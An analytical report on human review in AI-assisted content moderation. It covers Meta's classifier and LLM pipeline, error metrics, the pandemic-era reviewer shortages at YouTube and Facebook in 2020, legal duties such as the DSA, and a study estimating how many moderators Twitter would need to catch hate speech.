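# Human Review in AI-Assisted Content Moderation, With and Without Legal Mandates

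## How automated moderation works and where people review it

Content moderation means deciding whether posts or accounts break a platform's rules or the law, and acting on that decision. On the largest platforms, software does most of this work. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta, which owns both, removed less than 1% of them, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). No workforce could read all of that, so platforms rely on classifiers, AI models that score or label a post by how likely it is to break a rule, and pass only a small part to people. In human review, a person examines a post or account and can change the decision about it. Some laws require such review, and some require platforms to publish facts about it. Elsewhere, the company alone decides how much review to pay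 for.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Platforms organise moderation differently. Reddit, for instance, relies on volunteer moderators and a fairly simple rule-based filter. Facebook is a convenient platform for following a single post because Meta has publicly described most of its moderation steps. Suppose a user uploads a video of a brawl outside a football ground, with a sarcastic caption.

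Software compares a video with material the platform has already removed. If they match or nearly match, the platform takes the new copy down automatically or sends it to a reviewer for confirmation. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from a professional association for people who work in moderation, calls this method similarity learning. Near matches are hard to judge. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading image about public health. A second image is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar along the top. A third looks almost identical, but two changed words make its headline true. Matching loose enough to catch the screenshot also removes the true version, while stricter matching misses the screenshot.

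The brawl video matches nothing, so what happens to it depends on the classifiers. According to Meta, one group of engineers builds general models that recognise what is in a photo or what a text means, and another builds narrower models on top of them to predict particular violations, such as hate speech or graphic violence. A separate enforcement system uses these predictions to determine whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer. Because the two parts are separate, a company can remove more or fewer posts by changing the score at which deletion starts, without changing the model.

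According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), software may delete a post without human review if the post is nearly certain to break the rules, and it ranks less certain cases for review. Most removals are automatic, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. For the rest, Meta weighs how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. This is triage, the use of a classifier's scores to choose which posts people review first. A brawl video that spreads quickly is likely to reach a reviewer sooner than one that a few dozen people have watched. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless or trivial. A user's report still does not guarantee human review, since software closes some reports automatically.

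Each reviewer works through an individual queue. Some posts can be judged at a glance. For others, the system looks for a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, and it may attach background information, such as a note that a word can be a slur or an expression of pride depending on who uses it. Reviewers can pass hard cases to specialists, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Reviewers can still disagree about the same post. In May 2023, a news outlet posted a video of a Pakistani politician calling in parliament for public officials, including himself, to be hanged. Meta's systems flagged it 45 times. One reviewer found a violation and another found none, and in-house experts then decided that the video could stay. The Oversight Board, a semi-independent panel that reviews a small number of disputes over Meta's decisions, agreed with the experts.

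Since 2025, large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, have taken over some of the work of human reviewers. An LLM can take the written rule as part of its input, whereas an older classifier learned the rule only from labelled examples. Meta first described a limited use, in which LLMs cleared posts that the company was "highly confident" broke no rule, leaving reviewers more time for other posts (WYSU, 2025). By March 2026, Meta planned to adopt "AI-first enforcement" wherever the new systems had consistently outperformed the existing ones in tests, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). A few months later, LLMs had replaced about half of all requests for human review, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta had trained the models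 partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals, so they reflect those reviewers' judgement to some degree, even where no person now sees the post.

If the platform removes the brawl video, it notifies the uploader. In the EU, the notice must include a statement of reasons, which the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires for each moderation decision. The uploader can then appeal, though Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* makes an exception for extreme safety concerns. Meta promises that people make the final decision on appeals against the loss of a whole account, but makes no such promise for a single post. The DSA goes further and bars platforms from deciding complaints by automation alone.

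### Where a person can act

A person can review a post in the queue, before any removal, or on appeal, after the user has objected. A reviewer who clears a queued post usually spares its author any interruption, but a successful appeal restores a post that may already have lost most of its audience. Appeals also happen only if the author takes the trouble to file one.

People also check samples of past decisions. Meta estimates how often it removes the wrong things by having people relabel a sample of removed posts. Two people may label the same post, with a third to break a tie, according to Meta's *Precision*. These checks restore few individual posts, but they can reveal an error that affects thousands. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* asks for regular audits of this kind to check how the LLMs actually perform, with people involved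 in retraining the models afterwards.

Finally, people write the rules and train the models. Each reviewer's decision becomes a training example, which is one reason Meta prefers to give reviewers difficult posts, because confirming obvious cases improves the classifier very little. A reviewer in the queue decides one post at a time, while someone who redrafts a rule or corrects labels in the training data changes the outcome for every later post of the same kind, though users never see that person's name on a decision. A company that says people remain central to its moderation could mean any of these jobs.

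### Measuring the errors

A moderation system can take down a post that broke no rule (a wrongful removal, or false positive) or leave up one that did (a false negative). Two ratios describe these errors:

- Precision = correct removals ÷ all removals
- Recall = violating posts caught ÷ all violating posts

Prevalence is the share of content, or of views of content, that breaks a rule, and the two versions can differ widely. Meta uses views, so a prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content. A post counts once for each view, so one that nobody saw does not affect the figure. The measure reflects what users were exposed to after the platform had filtered content.

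When violations are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can flag more innocent posts than violating ones. Suppose 0.3% of 1,000,000 posts violate a rule (prevalence by posts, not views), which makes 3,000 violations. A classifier catches 90% of these, or 2,700, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 997,000 posts, or 9,970. If the platform removed every flagged post, its precision would be 2,700 ÷ 12,670, or about 21%, so roughly four in five removals would be mistakes.

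Now the platform sends all 12,670 flagged posts to reviewers, who handle 100 an hour and are right 90% of the time. The work takes about 127 hours. The reviewers confirm 2,430 of the true violations and mistakenly clear 270. They clear 8,973 of the posts that broke no rules and mistakenly remove 997.

| | Violating posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
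| Classifier alone | 2,700 | 9,970 | 21% | 90% |
| Classifier, then reviewers | 2,430 | 997 | 71% | 81% |

Review therefore more than triples precision, but it takes 127 hours of labour and restores 270 violations that the classifier had caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the rule being enforced. Most people would accept it for spam, but for threats of violence, restoring 270 posts might matter more than preventing several thousand wrongful removals.

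The gain also depends on reviewers judging each post independently of the flag. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, would reduce it. If the same reviewers accepted 30% of the wrong flags instead of 10%, they would remove 2,991 innocent posts, and precision would reach only 45%. A better classifier that caught the same 2,700 violations but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent posts would have a precision of 73% without any review, and would lose none of the 270 violations that reviewers would wrongly clear. The case for replacing reviewers with stronger models rests on this arithmetic, which holds only if the stronger model's error rate on ordinary posts really is that low.

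Meta's published figures look far better than those in the table. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision at the end of the first half of 2026 as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. Meta also stated that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users posted. Both figures can be true, but the second is a poor measure of how accurate the removals are. In the invented example, the platform wrongly removes 997 posts in a million after review, which is also just under 0.1%, yet 29% of its removals are wrong.

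Recall is harder to measure because someone has to find the violations that were never flagged. In the example, there are 300 among 987,330 unflagged posts, or about one in 3,300. Finding 100 by random sampling would mean reading about 330,000 posts, which would take 3,300 hours at the pace above. Platforms can reduce this work by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. Meta does this for some of its prevalence estimates, and for the rarest violations it publishes only an upper limit.

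All of these measures depend on someone's judgement of what "truly" violates a rule, and that judgement can shift. The estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and work organisation that altered how they labelled the samples, so users may have seen no more nudity than before. Meta also said it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence, which could make the estimates cheaper and steadier. But if similar models both enforce a rule and measure the results, errors they share will not show up in the figures unless people continue to label a separate sample.

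### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Outsiders rarely have access to labelled samples, but they often have the overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions that the platform reverses. This rate does not measure the share of all decisions that were wrong, because only some users appeal, and they are not a random selection.

The overturn rate on appeal can be far from the share of removals that are errors. In the table's second row, the platform has removed 3,427 posts, 997 of them wrongly, so 29% of its removals are errors. This example assumes that it decides every appeal correctly. If 10% of the wrongly treated users and only 2% of the rule-breakers appeal, the platform receives about 149 appeals and grants 100, an overturn rate of 67%. If 30% of the rule-breakers appeal instead, as spammers with nothing to lose might, it receives about 829 appeals and again grants 100. The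 overturn rate is then 12%, even though the removals and errors are the same.

In real appeals, the platform may also decide wrongly. A low overturn rate can result from accurate removals or from an appeal process that upholds whatever was decided first. Successful appeals also don't account for every correction. Meta says it also restores posts when it discovers a mistake itself or when circumstances change. An overturn rate is still useful for tracking one platform over time if the appeal rules and the people who appeal stay much the same.

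### Reasons for involving a person

Precision and recall are relevant to only one of the reasons people give for human review. In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a lawmaker might want a person to play in an automated decision, and point out that lawmakers seldom say which one they intend. They argue that unless lawmakers specify the role, nobody can judge whether adding the person worked.

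Correction is the most obvious role. A person may catch a plain mistake, adjust a generally sound rule to an unusual case, or counteract a bias in the system. The authors' cautionary tale comes from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency let software accuse people of fraud and seize their tax refunds and wages with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were wrong. The comparison supports human review and also shows its limits, because a process that falsely accuses people of fraud almost half the time is still a bad one. (The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways.)

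A second reason for human review is to justify decisions to the people they affect. People accept a decision more readily, and can contest it more effectively, when someone gives them reasons, and many AI systems cannot supply satisfying ones. However, Crootof and colleagues recognise that the reviewer may not know why the software flagged the post either, and may construct an explanation afterwards.

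The argument from dignity holds that letting a machine make a significant decision about someone treats that person as an object. In its strong form, the argument holds that the presence of a human decision-maker is enough to prevent this. In the weaker form, which the authors find more acceptable, the human matters because he or she can listen, consider the circumstances and change the result. Accountability requires someone to answer for the outcome. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair if he or she has the time, information and authority to decide. A reviewer who lacks these becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang have called a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a system that others designed.

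The remaining five roles are to step in when the system breaks down, to slow it, to link it to its users, to preserve a job, and simply to prove that somebody did something. The role of stepping in during a breakdown is easy to underrate in moderation. Meta acknowledged that a software bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled its wrongful removals. Handling such a fault requires someone with the power to stop the system more than it requires an additional reviewer for each post.

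People disagree about which of these reasons apply to moderation. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), accept correction and justification but doubt most of the others. They do not believe that a glance at a post by a poorly paid, badly treated worker on the other side of the world serves the user's dignity. They would rather have a smaller, better-trained staff examine representative samples of decisions and use the results to fix the system. Their case is strong on correction, since fixing one fault can prevent thousands of wrongful removals. Their approach offers less to the uploader of the brawl video, who wants the video restored and its removal explained. Griffin and Stallman do support individual human review where the stakes are highest. They argue that people who lose access to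 a platform entirely should be able to appeal to a human being, with narrow exceptions such as spam accounts.

### Five kinds of legal duty

Laws apply to this process at different points. A removal deadline gives a platform a fixed time to take down unlawful posts after learning of them, but lets either a person or a machine make the decision. A staffing quota sets the number of reviewers a platform must employ, usually in proportion to its size or the volume of its content. A duty of human involvement in complaints applies only after a user objects, and prevents the platform from relying on software alone to answer. A disclosure duty requires the platform to publish how many reviewers it has and how often its systems err, but sets no required level for either. A duty of human confirmation bars a platform from reporting a user to the police until a person has looked at the material. The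 EU imposed this condition in 2021 for suspected child abuse images that nobody had previously identified.

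## YouTube and Facebook without most of their reviewers in 2020

None of these duties required YouTube or Facebook to keep people reviewing posts when the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices in March 2020. Facebook sent all its reviewers home, YouTube cut staffing at some of its review sites, and each company decided how much of the work to hand to software. The figures below describe the classifiers used in 2020. Models have changed greatly since then, including those Meta has been using to replace reviewers, so these figures are not a guide to what current classifiers can do.

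### YouTube removes more videos

YouTube normally used classifiers to find suspicious videos and reviewers to decide what to do with them. Software acted alone mainly against spam and copies of videos that reviewers had already removed. Every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers found that millions of videos flagged by software broke no rule. These false alarms were partly by design. Google, YouTube's parent company, wrote in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that it deliberately set the systems to flag anything that might violate a policy, and that they were "not always as accurate or granular" as human reviewers. Without reviewers to clear these videos, software would wrongly remove them.

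On 16 March YouTube announced that software would start removing some videos without human review. In the notice, part of a running log of its pandemic measures, YouTube (2021) warned that some of these videos would not break any rules and that appeals might take longer. It also promised not to issue strikes for unreviewed removals unless it had high confidence in them. A channel that gets three strikes in 90 days is removed from the platform. Twitter similarly said it would not permanently suspend anyone based on software alone, Michigan Public (2020) reported.

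YouTube chose to remove more videos, knowing that it would take down some innocent ones, rather than limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check. Limiting removals would have kept accuracy high but left more violating videos online. In two areas, violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted lower accuracy than usual. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 in the first quarter to 921,000 in the second, and child safety removals doubled, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Child safety, with 3.8 million videos removed, overtook spam as the most common reason for removal. The category also includes dares, challenges and other innocently posted videos that might endanger minors.

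The counts in the table come from YouTube's quarterly transparency reports, as reported by Engadget in *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), Tubefilter in *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter After COVID* and MyJoyOnline (2020). The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
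| Appeals | 108,779 | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 23,471 | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Overturn rate | 22% | 25% | about 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The 2019 column is only roughly comparable with the others because in June 2020 YouTube changed how it counted appeals, and it also corrected the reinstatement figures for that quarter, according to its log of data changes (YouTube, 2025).

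Removals rose by a factor of about 1.9 by YouTube's own counts, though YouTube described the rise as more than a doubling. Even the lower figure overstates the change, because removals in the first quarter were unusually low, about two million below normal according to WARC (2020), a marketing research service. YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in the second quarter of 2019, when reviewers were working as usual, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter in* (2020). Removals in the second quarter of 2020 were 27% higher than that.

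The appeals are more informative. Uploaders appealed about the same share of removals in the first and second quarters of 2020, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. Removals also roughly doubled, so confirmed mistakes grew about fourfold. Together with YouTube's admission that it had accepted more errors, this is good evidence that wrongful removals became more common.

It is much harder to work out how common wrongful removals were. If YouTube decided every appeal correctly, at least 1.4% of the second quarter's removals were wrong, but 97% of all removals were never appealed. An error rate of 2% would mean that about seven in ten uploaders whose videos were wrongly removed appealed and won, while a rate of 30% would mean that about one in twenty did. The published figures are compatible with either rate, though the lower one would require an extraordinarily high rate of appeals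 among those uploaders. Without a strike on the channel, an uploader had less to gain from appealing than before. Nobody had watched 42% of the removed videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), so many uploaders may not have thought an appeal worth the trouble.

YouTube gives each appeal to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Before the pandemic, this often meant a second human opinion on the video. In the spring of 2020, an appeal was often the first time a person had reviewed it. YouTube also put extra staff on appeals that quarter, so part of its human review now came after removal instead of before, and only for uploaders who appealed.

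Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reports that YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times in September 2020 that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. The blog post *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the newspaper's reporters, Alex Barker and Hannah Murphy, describing the machines as "overzealous censors". The return was incomplete, and in April 2021, with infections rising in parts of the world, YouTube told users that it would continue to rely more on technology.

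For one later quarter, Google's appeals page lists 9,456,987 removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements. The overturn rate had dropped to 15%, well below its level before the pandemic. However, uploaders were now appealing about 5% of removals, and YouTube reinstated 0.8% of removed videos, close to the 0.7% of early 2020. The overturn rate may have fallen more because of a change in who appealed than because decisions improved.

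It is unclear what viewers gained from the stricter regime. Dave (2021) reported for Reuters that YouTube's violative view rate, its name for prevalence by views, was about 1.6 million per billion in late 2020, roughly the same as a year earlier. In the first weeks after reviewers left, YouTube could not check its whole sample of watched videos because it was also short of people to do the checking. YouTube cautions that data from part of that period may not be representative. The rate also excludes spam, and it cannot capture wrongful removals because removed videos get no views.

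### Facebook and Instagram act on less suicide and abuse content

The loss of reviewers had a different effect at Facebook, as Meta was then called. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had warned in March that "we may be a little less effective in the near term". In August Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president for integrity, reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) that Facebook and Instagram had acted on less suicide and self-injury content, and that Instagram had also acted on less child nudity and sexual exploitation. The table combines the counts in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) with those for the following quarter in Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

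| Pieces of content acted on, 2020 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,400 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
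| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

On Facebook itself, the company acted on 911,000 pieces of suicide and self-injury content, down from 1.7 million, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury, Child* (2020). These are the figures Facebook first published. The company later revised several, including those for suicide content and for violent and graphic content on Facebook, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*.

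In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), a reporter asked Rosen roughly why software had not made up the difference for images of abuse and self-harm, which a company would seem to want to automate. Rosen answered that reviewers could do much of their work from home, but not this part, because people cannot easily look at such graphic material with their families around. Facebook therefore started bringing a small number of reviewers back into offices.

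Software also depended on those reviewers. Matching software applies a reviewer's decision to every copy of an image, so one missing decision can leave many posts online. Facebook said the loss "compounds after a while", according to Silicon Republic (2020).

Facebook tried to limit the damage by speeding up its planned move to AI triage, which put live videos and posts that suggested an imminent suicide near the top of the queue. Rosen said the company had still dealt with the most harmful content in each category. If so, the fall in the counts overstates the harm that remained online, but Facebook published no breakdown by severity to check this against.

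Action on hate speech more than doubled on Facebook in the same quarter and quadrupled on Instagram. Rosen attributed the rise to better detection and to more automation in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. A French journalist suggested that people stuck at home might have been posting more hate, as several French campaign groups believed. Rosen repeated that automation was the cause. Facebook published no estimate of hate speech prevalence until the third quarter, when it put the figure at 0.10–0.11% of views, so neither explanation could be tested against an earlier estimate.

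Facebook had also largely stopped taking appeals, so there was no good way to tell how many of those 22.5 million decisions were wrong. Users could still register disagreement when a post was removed. Staff examined these complaints in aggregate for signs of a faulty rule or classifier, and restored some posts. This resembles the systemic checking that Griffin and Stallman recommend, except that complaints are not a representative sample. A user whose post was removed because of an isolated mistake had little chance of getting it back.

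### How much the shortage proves

Researchers call an event like this a natural experiment because something outside their control changes one condition for reasons unrelated to the outcome they want to study. Companies normally automate first where their software performs best, so comparing automated categories with reviewed ones tends to make the software look better than it is. In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic took reviewers off the difficult categories as well as the easy ones.

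Other things changed at the same time, however, so this was not a clean experiment. YouTube let software delete videos that the software would previously only have flagged. Facebook introduced a new ranking system and extended its detection of hate speech to more languages. The material changed too. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of suspected abuse, recorded 106% more suspected cases in March 2020 than a year earlier. If violations on Instagram increased similarly while its reviewers and software acted on half as many posts, recall fell by more than the table suggests.

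The size of the shortage is also unknown, so nobody can calculate how many errors each missing reviewer would have prevented. A journalist asked on the August call whether human review had fallen by a half or a third. Rosen had no exact figure and said only that most reviewers were back online by then, working from home.

Facebook acted on 5 million pieces of suicide content in the last quarter of 2019 and 1.7 million in the next quarter, which was nearly over when the reviewers went home. Most of that drop must have had another cause, though it could easily be blamed on the reviewer shortage. Instagram provides better evidence of the shortage's effect. Its count fell by almost four-fifths in the first full quarter without normal staffing and returned to its old level in the next, as Facebook restored some of its review capacity. Better detection may have helped with the recovery, but it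 can hardly explain the fall.

The two companies' results support a fairly firm conclusion that the technology of the time could not fully replace reviewers. YouTube could not maintain both its accuracy and its reach without them, as its managers acknowledged when they described the choice they faced. Without reviewers, whether a platform removes too much or too little depends on what it lets software do with flags that nobody has checked. Child safety removals doubled on YouTube, while action on child exploitation halved on Instagram, but the two categories cover different things, so the figures do not directly compare the companies' software.

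Both companies also began to restore human review within months, though no law required it. YouTube had a commercial reason to avoid wrongful removals, since it depends on the people who make its videos, and it kept appeals open throughout. Facebook's users had less protection because the company decided it could do without appeals in an emergency, and none of the five kinds of duty described above prevented this in 2020. The DSA, which the EU adopted two years later, made a complaints procedure compulsory for large platforms.

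## Hate speech on Twitter: what reviewers add to AI and what they would cost

YouTube and Facebook moderated worse when they were short of reviewers in 2020, but neither company published enough data to show how many reviewers it needed. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated this for hate speech on Twitter, now X. They measured how much hate speech disappeared from the platform, tested whether AI could have made the moderation decisions alone, and simulated a system in which AI chose tweets for people to review.

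### One day of tweets

The study starts from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted on 21 September 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter. An earlier research project had saved each one roughly ten minutes after it appeared. Tonneau and colleagues excluded the retweets and sampled tweets in eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and from four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). For each of these twelve groups, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with a chance of selection proportional to engagement, the number of likes, replies and shares a tweet had received in its first ten minutes. This gave them 540,000 tweets in total.

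Three native speakers read the text of each tweet and labelled it hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was used. Following Twitter's policy at the time, a tweet was hateful if it attacked a protected group, such as a religion or nationality, or incited violence against it. Insults and profanity that targeted no such group counted as offensive, and Twitter's hate policy allowed them. People find this line hard to draw, and the labellers' agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The first author therefore rechecked every tweet that any labeller had called hateful.

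Of the 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages, 706 were hateful, or 0.29% of tweets (not of views). The share ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. Across the eight languages, this amounts to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day, about 11,000 of which threatened or called for violence. Despite its size, the sample contained few hateful tweets, with only 58 in the random English sample.

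### What Twitter removed

Five months later, 144 of the 706 hateful tweets (20.4%) were gone. Twitter's data did not show whether the company or the author had deleted a particular tweet, so authors may have deleted some themselves. Account suspensions, which only Twitter could impose, removed 8.6% of the hateful tweets, so Twitter removed between 8.6% and 20.4% in total.

Many harmless tweets also disappear within five months, so the comparison with other tweets matters more. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users in the sample who posted hate and 8.2% of those who did not. After adjusting for language and some features of the tweets, a hateful tweet was 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than a non-hateful one, with a margin of error that includes zero. The gap was 29 points for scams and 17 points for adult content, both measured against neutral tweets. Automated accounts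 often post such material, and software may recognise them easily, but that explains only part of the difference. Adjusting for account features such as age and number of followers reduced the gaps from 38 and 23 points to 29 and 17, and adding signs of automation reduced them only slightly further, to 27.5 and 16.9.

Severity seems to have made little difference. Twelve of the 60 violent tweets were gone, the same proportion as for the rest, although with so few cases the study could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points. Twitter also did not concentrate on the tweets that spread fastest. In the sample weighted by engagement, hateful tweets with more early engagement were slightly less likely to disappear, whereas triage by harm and reach should make them more likely to.

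Tonneau and colleagues cite even lower estimates for the period: Twitter removed 3.6% of hateful English tweets within a month in 2020, and Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021, according to leaked documents.

The audit would have missed any tweets that Twitter removed in the ten minutes before collection. To check for such removals, the researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all Jews, and found five tweets that used them in earnest. They took this as a sign that Twitter had removed very little so early. But the search might also have found about five among the day's 375 million tweets if a filter had already removed most of them, so it does not establish that early removals were rare.

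Twitter could also show a tweet to fewer people instead of removing it. The researchers had no view counts, but they found no evidence that Twitter was systematically hiding violent hate, because it did not attract less engagement than comparable tweets. The lack of view counts would matter much more in an audit of X today. X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) lists 475,708 restrictions on the reach of posts for hateful conduct between October 2023 and March 2024, and 3,598 removals. Software imposed 92% of the restrictions without a reviewer. An audit that counted only removed posts would miss more than 99% of these restrictions and removals.

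### Why AI failed as a judge but worked for triage

Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five popular free classifiers in each language, along with Perspective API (a Google service that scores text for toxicity) and GPT-5.1 (a large language model from OpenAI). Perspective API did best of the classifiers in all eight languages. But no threshold for automatic removal gave both high precision and high recall in any language.

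Published tests had made such classifiers look far better. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of test, using tweets from the same day and a broader definition of hate. Average precision, which averages a classifier's precision over all levels of recall, was 87% on sentences written to test classifiers, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on a random sample of real tweets. Real tweets contain much less hate than the academic datasets and a great deal of ordinary rudeness, which classifiers mistake for hate. The classifiers also made mistakes on tweets that quoted hate without endorsing it, such as one asking whether it was a political scientist who had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

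In the 2026 study, however, about half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of the classifier's scores. Suppose people post a million tweets in one language and 2,900 are hateful, in line with the average prevalence. The top 3.2% contains 32,000 tweets, of which 1,450 are hateful. If software deleted all 32,000, about 21 in every 22 deletions would be wrong, so the scores are useless for automatic deletion. Reviewers working through the same list would find a hateful tweet in every 22 they read, compared with one in every 345 if they read at random, so they would find about 16 times as many per hour.

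GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate, but with very low precision. The test's design weakens this result as evidence against language models. The researchers used the model zero-shot, with written instructions but no labelled examples, and it judged each tweet without the surrounding conversation. Their instructions also defined hate more broadly than the labellers' rules did, covering age, disability and "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, so some apparent false positives may have fitted the instructions but not Twitter's policy. Because the model answered only yes or no, the study could not test whether it would rank tweets better than Perspective API.

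Tonneau and colleagues argue that moderation without human review sharply increases errors. Their results support this well for the public classifiers they tested, but only weakly for the kind of system Meta now uses. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and Meta trained its own partly on reviewers' decisions.

Google is closing Perspective API on 31 December 2026, according to the service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to repeat the triage test on new tweets with the same classifier after that. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for research that relied on the service as a measuring instrument.

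### From a ranking to a number of reviewers

The simulation ranks a day's tweets in each language by a priority score:

Priority = hate score × log(1 + engagement in the first ten minutes)

The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from crowding out tweets that are more clearly hateful but have smaller audiences. Moderators work down the list until their time runs out. Each reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three people read every tweet:

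Tweets reviewed per day = moderators × 100 × 8 ÷ 3

One moderator therefore adds about 267 reviewed tweets a day. The reading speed is at the upper end of what has been reported, since reviewers at large platforms handle 600 to 800 items a day, many of which take longer to judge than a short text.

The researchers based staffing on figures X published in late 2023 under the DSA. X had 2,294 moderators, all of whom could work in English, including 52 who spoke French and 41 who spoke Portuguese, according to DutchNews.nl's *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). Fortune (2023) adds that 81 spoke German, 20 Spanish and 12 Arabic. Hate speech accounted for 31% of X's manual moderation decisions in 2024, so the researchers assigned 31% of each language's moderators to it in their simulation. That gives German 25 full-time hate speech moderators, who can review about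 6,700 tweets a day, or roughly 0.5% of all German tweets, calculated from the study's totals. Arabic gets fewer than four, who can review about 1,000 of some 12 million tweets.

With this staff, moderation would prevent 24.5% of exposure to hate, measured as engagement with hateful tweets and averaged over the six languages for which X gave numbers. Almost all the benefit is in English, French and German, and it is close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The Arabic figure may be too low. DutchNews.nl describes the 2,294 moderators as X's global team, but Fortune describes them as moderators in the EU. If Fortune is right, X may have had Arabic-speaking reviewers elsewhere whom the simulation leaves out.

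The simulation also assumes that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they see, and it does not count the non-hateful tweets they remove by mistake. There could be many such mistakes because most tweets in the queue are not hateful. The table shows the result for the 32,000 top-scored tweets from the example above if each reviewer misjudges 5% of the tweets they read. It compares one person deciding with three people deciding by majority, assuming the three make their mistakes independently.

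| | Hateful tweets removed | Innocent tweets removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per tweet | 1,378 | 1,528 | 47% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 1,439 | 221 | 87% |

Using three reviewers instead of one barely changes how much hate speech is removed, but it prevents most wrongful removals. The benefit in practice would be smaller, since all three are likely to misjudge an ambiguous tweet. Tonneau and colleagues chose three reviewers because their own labellers disagreed so often. They note that large platforms commonly rely on one reviewer or on software alone.

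### The price, and the fines

The researchers priced an hour of English-language review at 20 dollars, roughly the minimum that Facebook set for its US moderators in 2019. For other languages, they adjusted the wage to the cost of living in the most populous country that speaks the language. The adjusted wage is 15.15 dollars for German and 4.53 dollars for Arabic, based on Egypt. They budgeted for staffing each position eight hours a day, every day of the year. The percentages in the table are shares of Twitter's revenue of 5.08 billion dollars in 2021, the last full year it reported before Musk took it private.

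| Goal and method | Positions, all eight languages | English, share of revenue | German, million dollars a year | All eight languages, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure, three reviewers per tweet | 21,665 | 1.3% | 20.7 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure, one reviewer per tweet | 7,222 | 0.4% | 6.9 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets, three reviewers per tweet | 26,654 | 8.2% | 13.6 | 16.6% |

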